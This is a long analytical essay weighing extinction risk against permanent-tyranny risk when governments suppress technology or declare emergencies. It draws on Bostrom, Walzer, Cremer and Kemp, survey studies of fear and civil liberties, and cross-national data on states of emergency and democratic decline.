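Suppose a government is considering whether to suppress a technology. Let D be the amount by which suppression would cut the probability of extinction, and L the loss from extinction. Let q be the chance that suppression leads to a permanent tyranny that would not otherwise have arisen, and T the loss from that tyranny. C is the value of the ordinary benefits forgone, such as medicines nobody develops. The government should suppress the technology if

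D × L > q × T + C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100, T is 60, C is 1, and suppression cuts the probability of extinction by 5 percentage points. The left side is then 5. If q is 2%, the right side is 2.2 and suppression is the better choice, but if q is 10%, the right side is 7 and suppression is the worse choice. The two sides are equal when q is a little under 7%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger, the effect of the measure and the badness of every outcome, and still disagree about suppression because one trusts the government slightly more.

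D and q depend on the measure as well as the danger, so a government should compare a measure with the best alternative as well as with inaction. Suppose full suppression would cut the extinction risk by 5 points with a q of 2%, for a net benefit of 2.8. If a licensing scheme would cut the risk by 4 points with a q of 0.5% and a C of 0.5, its net benefit would be 3.2. The government should then choose licensing, even though suppression passes the test.

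Measures to prevent extinction could also have the opposite of their expected effect on the risk of tyranny or of extinction. Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse project begun in a panic. A measure that drove dangerous research underground could make extinction more likely.

### Fanaticism

Some philosophers think that 100 is far too low for L, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. If L is raised to 1,000,000 while q stays at 10% and T and C are unchanged, a D of 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000, is enough to justify suppression, by 10 to 7. With a larger L, an even smaller D would be enough.

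This is an example of fanaticism, the view that a large enough gain outweighs any ordinary loss, however unlikely the gain is. Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a quadrillion happy days or more in exchange for a wallet. They also quote an earlier calculation by Bostrom that, given even a 1% chance of an enormous future population, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. A government that reasoned this way could defend almost any power, since nobody can show that a danger's probability is less than one in 100,000.

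But the calculation raised L and left T at 60. If future generations make extinction worse, they also make permanent tyranny worse, because they would have to live under it. If T rises in proportion, to 600,000, the right side becomes 60,001, and suppression has to cut the probability of extinction by more than 6 percentage points. C now hardly matters, and the size of the future cancels out because it raises L and T in the same proportion, so the rule is roughly that D must exceed 0.6 times q.

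Fanatical reasoning can then rule out suppression as easily as it can require it. With a D of 0.001%, a q of only 0.002% makes suppression the worse option, by 13 to 10. The result depends on the ratio of these two tiny probabilities, which nobody knows how to estimate.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers permanent tyranny, so it makes sense to treat the two losses alike. *Singleton*, an essay on world government published on GreaterWrong, says that a single world government would reduce most of the large risks, but that a stable and tyrannical one would itself be an existential risk. A 2017 report from the Global Priorities Project, quoted by Annabaa (2020), said that a long future under a particularly brutal global regime could arguably be worse than extinction. T would then be larger than L, and suppression would have to prevent more extinction risk than it added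 in tyranny risk.

This defence against fanaticism requires the tyranny to be permanent, or nearly so. If the million units of L stand for a million years of good life, a regime that spoiled 60% of the value of a thousand years would lose only 600 units. If q is 10%, a D just above 0.006% would then justify suppression.

L may also be much smaller than a million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries, so saving it from one danger would gain little. L is enormous only if the risk falls and stays low. If suppression keeps the risk low, the suppression has to continue for as long as the danger does.

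Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot use the usual argument from future generations, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people now alive must make extreme sacrifices. They would rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

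The economist Bryan Caplan calculated at Econlib (2008) that if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. At the same rate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would be worth $70 trillion. Even counting only people now alive, that would justify a great deal of spending, but not unlimited spending on any risk, however small. The method is less useful for judging surveillance, because there is no comparable agreed dollar value for a loss of liberty.

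### Walzer's supreme emergency

The formula treats a violation of rights as one more harm to weigh. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gives rights more weight. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that even a country fighting a just war may not deliberately kill civilians to win it. He allows one possible exception, which he calls a "supreme emergency", borrowing Churchill's phrase.

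Walzer accepts a plea of supreme emergency only when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, far worse than ordinary military defeat. His main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks Britain could plausibly make this plea when it faced Nazi Germany without major allies and had hardly any other means of attack. Even then, in his view, leaders who order such killing do wrong and bear the guilt for it. By his standards, the plea failed once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, but the bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that.

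Extinction easily passes the test of gravity. Permanent tyranny probably would too, since Walzer's model of an extraordinary evil was Nazi rule, so a government that cites the danger of extinction must also take the danger of permanent tyranny into account.

The requirement of imminence is much harder to meet. A virus that someone is about to release would meet it, but a technology that might become lethal in twenty years would not. The requirement is useful because a distant danger leaves time to look for other remedies and better evidence. Bostrom's point about timing challenges this requirement. If the last effective chance to act comes before the danger is visible, a government that waits until the danger is imminent will act too late.

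One could therefore replace imminence with a last-chance test, which would allow exceptional measures when delay would remove the only remedy that works. This is reasonable in principle but easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that the last chance is now. Cremer and Kemp point to an earlier paper by Bostrom, from 2002, on technologies that could cause extinction, such as tiny machines that destroy the biosphere. Bostrom wrote that if no treaty controlled these technologies, other states should treat even a decision to develop one as an act of aggression, which would justify infringing the developer's sovereignty.

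Walzer's acceptance of nuclear deterrence leaves him with Rossiter's problem of an emergency that never ends. Deterrence works by threatening to kill millions of civilians, and Walzer accepted it reluctantly because he saw no practical alternative. He acknowledged that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition.

Most suppression of technology does not need Walzer's excuse of supreme emergency, however. His tests are about killing innocent people, and requiring a licence for risky experiments or imposing a two-year moratorium violates far less important rights, if any. A slow or uncertain danger can justify such measures on ordinary grounds. Bostrom expects that, after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Only something close to a supreme emergency could justify that policy, and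 a speculative danger does not qualify, however large it is.

### Surveillance or ruin

Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's framework presents a false choice between developing technologies so dangerous that only ubiquitous surveillance can contain them and stopping technological development. They say this choice arises because his definition of existential catastrophe includes stagnation. In their view, humanity could give up some dangerous inventions while still building defences against asteroids and volcanoes.

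Cremer and Kemp complain that Bostrom dismisses discontinuing "certain technological developments" as hardly realistic. But in the 2019 paper those words describe a halt to all technological development, and Bostrom adds that limited restrictions could be a good idea. The two sides are therefore closer on particular bans than their dispute suggests. They still disagree about catastrophic inventions that nobody has foreseen, which legislatures cannot ban in advance. Bostrom takes this as a reason for general powers of control, while Cremer and Kemp think it reckless to recommend such powers on the basis of a thought experiment.

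Their better objection is about who would operate the system. They say that the main creators of extreme dangers are military establishments, giant technology firms and powerful states, which often also control surveillance. They also find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Bostrom could reply that his panopticon would be far more intrusive than anything Americans have lived under, so the American record doesn't settle whether it would work. But then nobody has any evidence about D for such a system, and its defenders are asking the public to accept a known kind of danger without knowing how much the system would help.

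Cremer and Kemp argue for consulting citizens partly because they think ordinary people would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the odds of a space-faring utopia. That seems right, so requiring popular consent is probably a good safeguard against such trade-offs. But it may do little to stop measures driven by fear, if Bostrom is right about what the public would support after an attack.

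### Caplan and the liberal critics

In his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, Caplan roughly estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He warned that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the rationale for world government and so lead to the greater disaster. In his reading of the twentieth century, countries whose governments did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while some governments that campaigned all-out against it starved their people.

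The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, drawing on Caplan, supports Thiel's point that no rival could check a world state. Earlier totalitarian states had foreign rivals that could overthrow them or, as in the Soviet bloc, make their subjects restless by example. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that voters would have nowhere to emigrate to and would find it even harder than they do now to know what their government was doing. These are good arguments against a world state, but they apply much less to a treaty that bans one technology and leaves its members independent.

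Caplan's 5% also differs from the formula's q, because it covers every route to lasting tyranny, whereas q is only the increase that a particular measure would cause. Caplan told his readers at Econlib that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. His judgement that controls are the greater danger therefore depends partly on his low estimates for AI and the other threats in the book. One reader pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers, which poses little threat to liberty.

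*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks Bostrom more directly. It argues that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe, which would make D negative in the formula. States have a long record of massacring their own subjects. A global state would have to stay in power to protect humanity, so it would want nuclear weapons to deter breakaway regions and an AI to watch everyone. It would also have reason to suppress any invention that threatened its position, including inventions that protect people.

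The essay argues for faster and more open research, on the ground that most dangerous inventions have some technological antidote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new weapon carries a 2% risk of disaster each year until a defence arrives. If the defence takes ten years, the total risk is about 18%. If research moves twice as fast and the defence takes five years, the total risk is just under 10%. This improvement requires that a defence exists, that there is enough time to deploy it, and that faster research doesn't produce new weapons equally quickly. Bostrom doubts that nuclear weapons have any such defence. A virus might also spread around the world before anyone manufactured a vaccine.

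A commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom had claimed only one reason in favour of surveillance and had acknowledged its dangers. The essay's author admitted some loose wording but maintained that even the narrower claim was wrong. In Bostrom's defence, he is comparing a surveillance state with a world that would otherwise almost certainly face devastation. A bad government might be better than devastation, unless it was both permanent and about as bad as extinction.

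### Secrets

Information is a special case because a government can publish a withheld paper later but can never retrieve one it has published. This seems to favour secrecy when officials are unsure whether a paper is dangerous. But the argument will be equally strong every year, so a cautious official might never release anything. Meanwhile, researchers who could have found a defence do not know that one is needed.

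Secrecy is also hard to maintain. If 300 scientists know a dangerous fact and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Bostrom and his colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious person decides for everyone. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, since others may rediscover what the censor hides. He adds that scientists' known attempts to censor themselves look half-hearted and ineffectual, but that a successful attempt might leave no public record. The evidence on secrecy is therefore biased towards its failures.

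The greater problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the danger. In the worked example, suppression with a q of 2% was right because it cut the probability of extinction by 5 percentage points. If the true cut is 1 point, the comparison becomes 1 against 2.2 and suppression is wrong. Critics might find the mistake if the evidence is public, but if it is secret, only people with access can, and they may owe their jobs or authority to the higher estimate. Bostrom notes the objection that a government which defends drastic action with secret information becomes dangerously unaccountable. The Progressive magazine relied on this argument in the 1970s when it fought to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb.

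Experts working in secret can also underestimate a danger. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, weapons scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists had no chance to look for the error, though they might have missed it too.

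A government can lessen this problem without publishing the dangerous details. It can show them to scientists whose careers do not depend on the programme, let those scientists publish their conclusions about the size of the danger, and require officials to justify the secrecy again after a fixed time. This works less well when knowing that a danger exists would give an attacker the clue they need. Szilard faced that difficulty in Bostrom's story, because any explanation good enough to convince his colleagues would also have told them where to look.

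## Surveys and experiments: whether fear raises support for restrictions

Bostrom expects that people who had seen cities burn would support locking up the innocent along with the guilty. Cremer and Kemp think that greater fear makes stronger emergency powers easier to justify, and in securitisation theory, exceptional measures require an audience that accepts them. Researchers have used surveys and a few experiments to test what frightened people will accept. Most of this work concerns terrorism and disease, so it can show how fear of those threats affects support for restrictions, but not how fear of extinction does.

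### After September 2001

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analysed a national survey of about 1,450 Americans that ran from mid-November 2001 to mid-January 2002. Respondents had to choose between security and a particular liberty. For example, they had to say whether the government should detain foreign terrorism suspects for as long as necessary or be required to charge them. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties.

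Support varied widely by measure. When forced to choose, 72% were willing to judge people guilty by association and 54% favoured national identity cards, but only 35% accepted wiretapping and 18% racial profiling. Michigan State University, where both researchers worked, announced that Americans were holding on to most of their liberties despite their fear.

In *Negative Liberty*, his later book on these surveys, Davis scored people by how often they chose liberty over security. After allowing for trust in government, ideology, race and other differences, scores were about 5 points lower out of 100 for each step up a four-level scale of concern about another attack on the country, a gap of about 14 points between the least and most concerned. Worry about one's own safety, such as fear of flying or opening the post, made no clear difference. These results support the critics a little, because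 extinction is a threat to everyone, not only to oneself.

People who distrusted the government were also less willing to give up liberties, and Davis and Silver reported that fear had less effect on them. The evidence for the second finding is weaker, because the combined effect of threat and trust in the book's regression is much smaller than its margin of error. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* also reports that African Americans were much less willing than whites or Latinos to trade liberties for security, and that liberals moved towards the conservative position when their sense of threat was high.

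When the researchers surveyed some of the same people again in 2003 and 2004, along with new ones, fear was still common but less closely tied to support for restrictions. About 80% were still concerned about another attack in 2004, compared with 85% at the start, but the correlation between concern and support for civil liberties had weakened from −0.24 to −0.13. Trust in government had dropped, and people whose trust fell between the last two surveys tended to become more protective of liberties. Changes in fear did very little to predict changes in support for liberties. Only 349 of the original respondents remained by then, so these results are less reliable than the first ones.

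Opinion of the Patriot Act itself changed less. In the second survey, 62% thought it would make them safer, and in the third 58% still did, even though the share who expected it to reduce their civil liberties rose from 40% to 46%. People can return to valuing civil liberties more highly without demanding the repeal of a law adopted out of fear.

In an experiment within the first survey, interviewers gave people a one-sentence argument against the answer they had just chosen. Of those who favoured indefinite detention, 42% moved towards civil liberties when asked to suppose that innocent people might spend a very long time locked up without charge. Of those who opposed it, 43% moved the other way when asked to suppose that detention would prevent crimes. Many people on both sides evidently had no settled view.

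High support for a restriction is also poor evidence that fear caused that support. John Sides, a political scientist writing in the Washington Monthly, quotes research that found most people who would give up civil liberties to fight terrorism would also give them up to fight other serious crimes. Support may already be high without fear, so the effect of fear is only how much it changes that support.

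### The Covid-19 surveys

A correlation like Davis and Silver's could arise because people who dislike civil liberties are also more easily frightened. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in two ways and on a much larger scale. They collected about 535,000 responses in weekly surveys of 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, and surveyed 13,352 people in seven countries in more detail in the spring of 2020.

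The detailed survey included an experiment in every country except China. A random half of respondents saw screens that explained how an epidemic grows exponentially, how it could overwhelm hospitals, and how public health measures could slow it. Everyone then answered questions about the danger and about the rights they would give up.

The message raised fear slightly, by 0.13 of a standard deviation. (A full standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average respondent and one more worried than five-sixths of the population.) Alsan and colleagues divided the message's effect on attitudes by its effect on fear to estimate what a full standard deviation of extra fear would do. Their headline figures are for that much larger increase, so multiplying them by 0.13 gives a rough estimate of the message's own effect on attitudes.

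| Response | Share in the control group | Estimated effect of one standard deviation of fear | Approximate effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would sacrifice own rights | 72% | 16 points | 2 points |
| Would relax privacy protections | 58% | 20 points | 2.6 points |
| Would accept government control of the media | 60% | 21 points | 2.7 points |
| Would suspend democratic procedures | 45% | 14 points | 1.8 points |
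| Wants a link to a contact-tracing app | 48% | 22 points | 2.8 points |

The larger estimates are imprecise. The 16-point figure is compatible with effects from about 1 to 31 points, and the figure for democratic procedures falls just short of statistical significance. Fear had no detectable effect on support for closing borders, telling people to stay at home or arresting those who went out, which is unexpected if fear makes people accept restrictions in general.

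Another problem is that the message told people both that the disease was dangerous and that public health measures work, so some may have accepted restrictions because they had learned what restrictions could do. The researchers checked whether new worries about the economy or surveillance explained the result, but those checks don't rule this out. The Copenhagen School would expect the combination to work, since its "grammar" of security requires both a threat and a way out.

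The second method avoids that problem. Alsan and colleagues used the weekly surveys to compare regions as local death rates rose and fell, adjusting for the restrictions in force and for earlier deaths. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in fear raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by about 10 points and willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 23. A surge in deaths could change opinions in other ways, such as through grief, but two quite different methods produced similar findings, so fear of the virus probably caused some of the support.

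The experiment measured attitudes only minutes after the message, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted. The weekly surveys give a better indication. By mid-June 2020, as cases and worry fell, willingness to sacrifice rights had dropped by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation. It was still high, averaging about 75% over the whole period. But if support falls when fear does, as it did over these few months, restrictions could outlast the support that fear created. Alsan and colleagues concluded that governments need safeguards to make sure restrictions end with the crisis.

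A message can also lower support for restrictions. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Some of them read about how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those readers became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently, though no more supportive of democratic procedures in general. Critics who warn about response risk can therefore influence opinion too.

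### Belief in the end of the world

Neither terrorism nor Covid-19 threatened to kill everyone. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues came closer to studying fear of existential danger in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, a preprint from January 2026. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then ran a main study with 1,409 Americans, some from several religious groups and others with no religion. About a third believed that the world would end within their lifetime.

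Participants considered one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They then said whether they would support extreme action against it. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* gives martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget as examples of such action. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, Billet said that believing the end is near predicted greater support for extreme action.

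UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who expected humans to cause the end of the world soon supported more extreme action, while those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Fear of catastrophic AI is fear of a human-caused end, so this finding gives some support to the critics' warning. Billet told DW that people who expect a utopia after the apocalypse, and a personal role in bringing it about, can tolerate threats that distress others.

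This support is weak, however, because the study measured beliefs without changing them. Someone with a generally dark view of the world might both expect it to end and want drastic action. The category of extreme action also mixes very different measures, and a voter who wants a huge budget for clean energy may not accept soldiers on the streets.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say humanity's end is near. An earlier survey of Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians found that 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out within a century at 50% or more. The researchers warned in the University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* (2015) that such answers probably expressed a general loss of faith in the future rather than a considered judgement of particular risks. People who believed extinction was that likely would presumably live differently.

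### Warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

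Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she had dismissed the extinction story as "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to be looking for a result that favoured it. The experiments show that a warning can raise the perception of existential danger, which is the first step in the critics' argument. But they measured only concern, and a reader may become more worried without wanting a ban.

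Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings of extinction move the public very far. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the end of humanity to their own lives. In their message testing, more personal subjects such as jobs, relationships and mental health did better. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they want effective messages, so they had no obvious reason to understate the power of fear. But they too studied engagement with the issue, which does not imply willingness to accept emergency powers.

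Polls suggest that many people who want restrictions on AI are not motivated by fear of extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one, but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if everyone in that 22% supported the pause, more than half of its supporters would still not have thought extinction even moderately likely. These levels are probably out of date after more than three years, but the gap suggests that support for a pause is not a reliable measure of existential fear.

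The best test of the critics' claim would be to vary the size of the danger people are warned about and measure their support for a ban, a pause or surveillance, but none of these studies did this. The result is hard to predict, because people warned of extinction might accept far more restriction than people warned of a lesser disaster, or they might ignore the warning.

### Elite panic

Researchers who study public fear may also be studying the wrong people. Disaster sociologists have long found that survivors mostly stay calm and help one another. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials are often the ones who panic, or who act badly because they expect the public to panic.

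New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the standard example. Rumours of mass murder in the Superdome, where thousands had taken shelter, turned out to be wildly exaggerated. Mayor Ray Nagin moved police from search and rescue to stopping looting while people were still trapped in their homes. Officials' fear of disorder probably led to deaths, and they didn't need a frightened public to demand the change.

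If this pattern is general, a survey of voters would miss the fear that matters most, which is the fear officials feel. But the evidence consists mainly of case studies, which sociologists may have chosen because officials behaved badly, and nobody has measured officials and citizens on the same scale. Fear of panic may also lead officials to reassure the public and do too little, rather than crack down. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he had played down the coronavirus because he didn't want to create a panic.

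### From opinion to policy

The timing of the surveys makes it hard to say that public fear produced the laws. President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, almost three weeks before Davis and Silver's interviews began. Alsan and colleagues asked their first questions on 30 March 2020, when Italy, France and Britain were already in lockdown. Some respondents may have been endorsing what their governments had already done.

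Surveys measure public support for restrictions, but voters do not draft emergency orders. Survey questions usually describe one measure and give a good reason for it, such as saving lives. A real order may run to dozens of pages, and its most important clauses may be those on how long the powers last and who can review them. Surveys also do not measure support for powers that officials keep secret.

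Legislators can refuse a power that the public supports. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge. Polls showed clear public support, but the House of Commons voted the proposal down that November. It approved 28 days instead, double the previous limit.

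## Cross-country statistics: what states of emergency do to democracies

Researchers study what happens to democracies under emergency powers by comparing many countries over several decades. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Its first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

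Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney explained their method in the Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. V-Dem researchers commonly treat a fall of at least a tenth of the full scale as substantial. Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases with records of declared emergencies from two sources and adjusted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality.

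Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same 43 years, so new cases cannot explain the rise from 59% to 75%. The researchers presumably changed how they coded the data or which statistical model they used. Either way, the estimate is sensitive to their choices, so the exact figure is unreliable. The 2019 edition compared emergencies to a fever, saying they may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed its decay. The 2020 edition dropped the comparison and made a bolder claim, that there is strong evidence that emergencies circumvent democratic processes in ways that might lead to decline. But the larger correlation does not help establish whether emergencies are a cause of democratic decline or a symptom of it.

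Lührmann and Rooney also reported that democracy collapsed in 86% of cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency. This is only slightly higher than the overall rate. Since 1900, roughly four in five democracies that began a serious decline have broken down, counting those with and without an emergency.

### From a relative risk to an absolute one

A 75% increase matters less when the baseline risk is small. Sixty democracies observed for 43 years would give at most 2,580 country-years, so 54 declines would be a rate of at least about 2.1% a year. Many of these countries were not democracies for the whole period, and if they averaged 30 years each, the rate would be 3%.

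If a decline begins in 3% of ordinary years, the chance in a year under emergency rule would be about 5.3%, or 4.8% using the 2019 figure. That is roughly two extra declines for every 100 years that democracies spend under emergency rule. No decline would begin in about 95 of those years.

The gap grows if the emergency continues. Over ten years, a 3% annual risk adds up to about 26%, and a 5.3% annual risk to about 42%. This assumes that the added risk stays the same every year, which nobody has shown. If the assumption is roughly right, the risk to a healthy democracy is modest in a short emergency but serious in one declared against a danger that never ends.

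### Symptom or cause

All of these figures depend on the assumption that emergencies cause the extra declines, but the correlation could arise even if they caused none. A president who intends to rule alone has an obvious reason to declare a state of emergency, and would probably attack the courts and the press even without one.

Emergencies could be correlated with democratic decline even if they didn't cause it, because would-be autocrats may govern under them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers observe 1,000 country-years. In 100 of them the leader is a would-be autocrat, and the chance that a decline begins is 15%. In the other 900 it is 2%. Declaring an emergency changes neither chance, but would-be autocrats govern under an emergency half the time and other leaders a fifth of the time. Declines would then begin in about 4.8% of emergency years and 2.8% of other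 years. The researchers would find that decline was about 70% more likely under an emergency, which is close to Lührmann and Rooney's result.

Adjusting for income and inequality doesn't solve this, because neither measures what a leader intends. Adjusting for whether democracy was already declining helps more, but a newly elected leader may have ambitions that have not yet affected any democracy rating.

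A severe crisis could also cause both the emergency and the democratic decline. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes three ways terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, many democracies that decline after attacks will have declared an emergency, but the emergency will not be the main reason for the decline. The essay also warns that the evidence that terrorism causes democratic decline is not robust.

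The measures of emergency rule and democratic decline may also overlap. V-Dem's experts rate things like press freedom and checks on the executive, which a government may lawfully restrict during an emergency. A country's score could therefore fall because of the emergency restrictions themselves, even if they all ended a year later.

Case studies give some idea of whether the emergency or the democratic decline came first. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had all been democracies for at least 15 consecutive years before they declined. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the comparison, the erosion often starts well before the most dramatic emergency. Turkey's government had tightened its control over the judiciary and the media before the failed coup of 2016, and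 South Korea's decline began about eleven years before its president's failed attempt at martial law in 2024. Hungary fits this pattern less well, because its government rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early on and used them to drive the rest of the decline.

Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries whose democracies had declined, so their comparison cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. The Institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. But the cases suggest that an emergency can do real harm even when democratic decline helped cause it. Turkey's president wanted more power before 2016, and the emergency then let him dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, which would have been much harder under ordinary law.

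### Emergencies that no leader arranged

Researchers can separate the effect of an emergency from the intentions behind it by studying natural disasters, which governments cannot arrange. In the *Introduction* (2024) to their book *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt treat natural disasters as independent of government policy, whereas terrorism and domestic turmoil seem to depend heavily on how a government behaves.

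Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* applied a similar distinction to consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline, but it did find one for emergencies that governments declared over man-made events at home. This suggests that much of the overall correlation comes from political conflict and from the leaders who declare emergencies during it. If the declarations themselves caused most of the decline, those made over floods and earthquakes should cause some too.

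This evidence doesn't show that emergency powers are harmless. A flood emergency may cover one province for a month, and a government rarely needs to silence its opponents to deal with a flood. Consolidated democracies are also the countries best able to resist abuse. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

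Bjørnskov and Voigt use natural disasters to ask whether emergency powers do any good. For this they needed a way to compare the powers that different constitutions grant. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, describe their Index of Emergency Powers, which draws on 351 current and defunct constitutions. It combines scores on six questions:

- What conditions justify an emergency?
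- Who can declare one?
- Who can end it?
- Who checks that the government's measures are legal?
- Who exercises the powers?
- What extra powers do they get?

About nine in ten constitutions now have emergency provisions, up from around 70% at the end of the Second World War, according to Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe*. The provisions have also become easier to invoke in some respects. The share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. The average number of accepted justifications grew from about one in 1950 to 1.7 in 2011, out of six, ranging from war to economic trouble.

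In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt divide the index into a measure of how hard the constitution makes it to declare an emergency and a measure of how much power the government gains by declaring one. They reason that a government considers its own gains as well as the danger. Two countries hit by the same hurricane may therefore respond differently because an emergency is easier to declare in one of them and gives its government more power.

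Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared the death tolls of natural disasters across countries, adjusting for each disaster's severity. To their surprise, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more after disasters where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters to enlarge their own power. Their book gives the example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930 and soon afterwards used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law.

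This design handles reverse causation better than Lührmann and Rooney's does, because nobody chose the disaster and the constitution was usually in place before it struck. But countries whose constitutions give presidents sweeping powers may also have worse building standards or slower ambulances, and controlling for the earthquake's force would not account for that. The study also compares the powers that constitutions grant, so it cannot show that using them killed anyone.

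The idea that governments use emergencies as a pretext for seizing power explains the loss of rights more easily than the loss of life. For this to explain the deaths as well, governments would have to neglect rescue work, as New Orleans did after Katrina. That is plausible, but the death tolls alone cannot confirm it.

Still, the finding is a problem for Posner and Vermeule's case for deference to the executive. If the executive's speed and knowledge were a large advantage, countries with stronger emergency powers should have fewer disaster deaths. Their defenders could reply that rescue after a hurricane depends on local knowledge, while stopping the release of a virus might depend on central command. The disaster data don't test that.

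### Unlawful emergencies

Governments also abuse emergency powers by breaking the rules that grant them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 853 declarations and judged 115 of them (just over 13%) unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it or kept it in place beyond the maximum term.

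Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Emergencies that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters, which is consistent with Peltz's finding. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful ones in countries in recession, in countries whose constitutions allow more justifications for an emergency, and in countries with two legislative chambers. Requiring a second chamber to approve the declaration was also associated with more unlawful emergencies, even though the requirement is meant as a safeguard. This may be because each extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break.

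Lawfulness is a poor measure of restraint because a constitution that permits almost anything is very hard to violate. The other 87% of emergencies were therefore not necessarily mild. Some governments, including Hungary's, changed the constitution first and then stayed within it.

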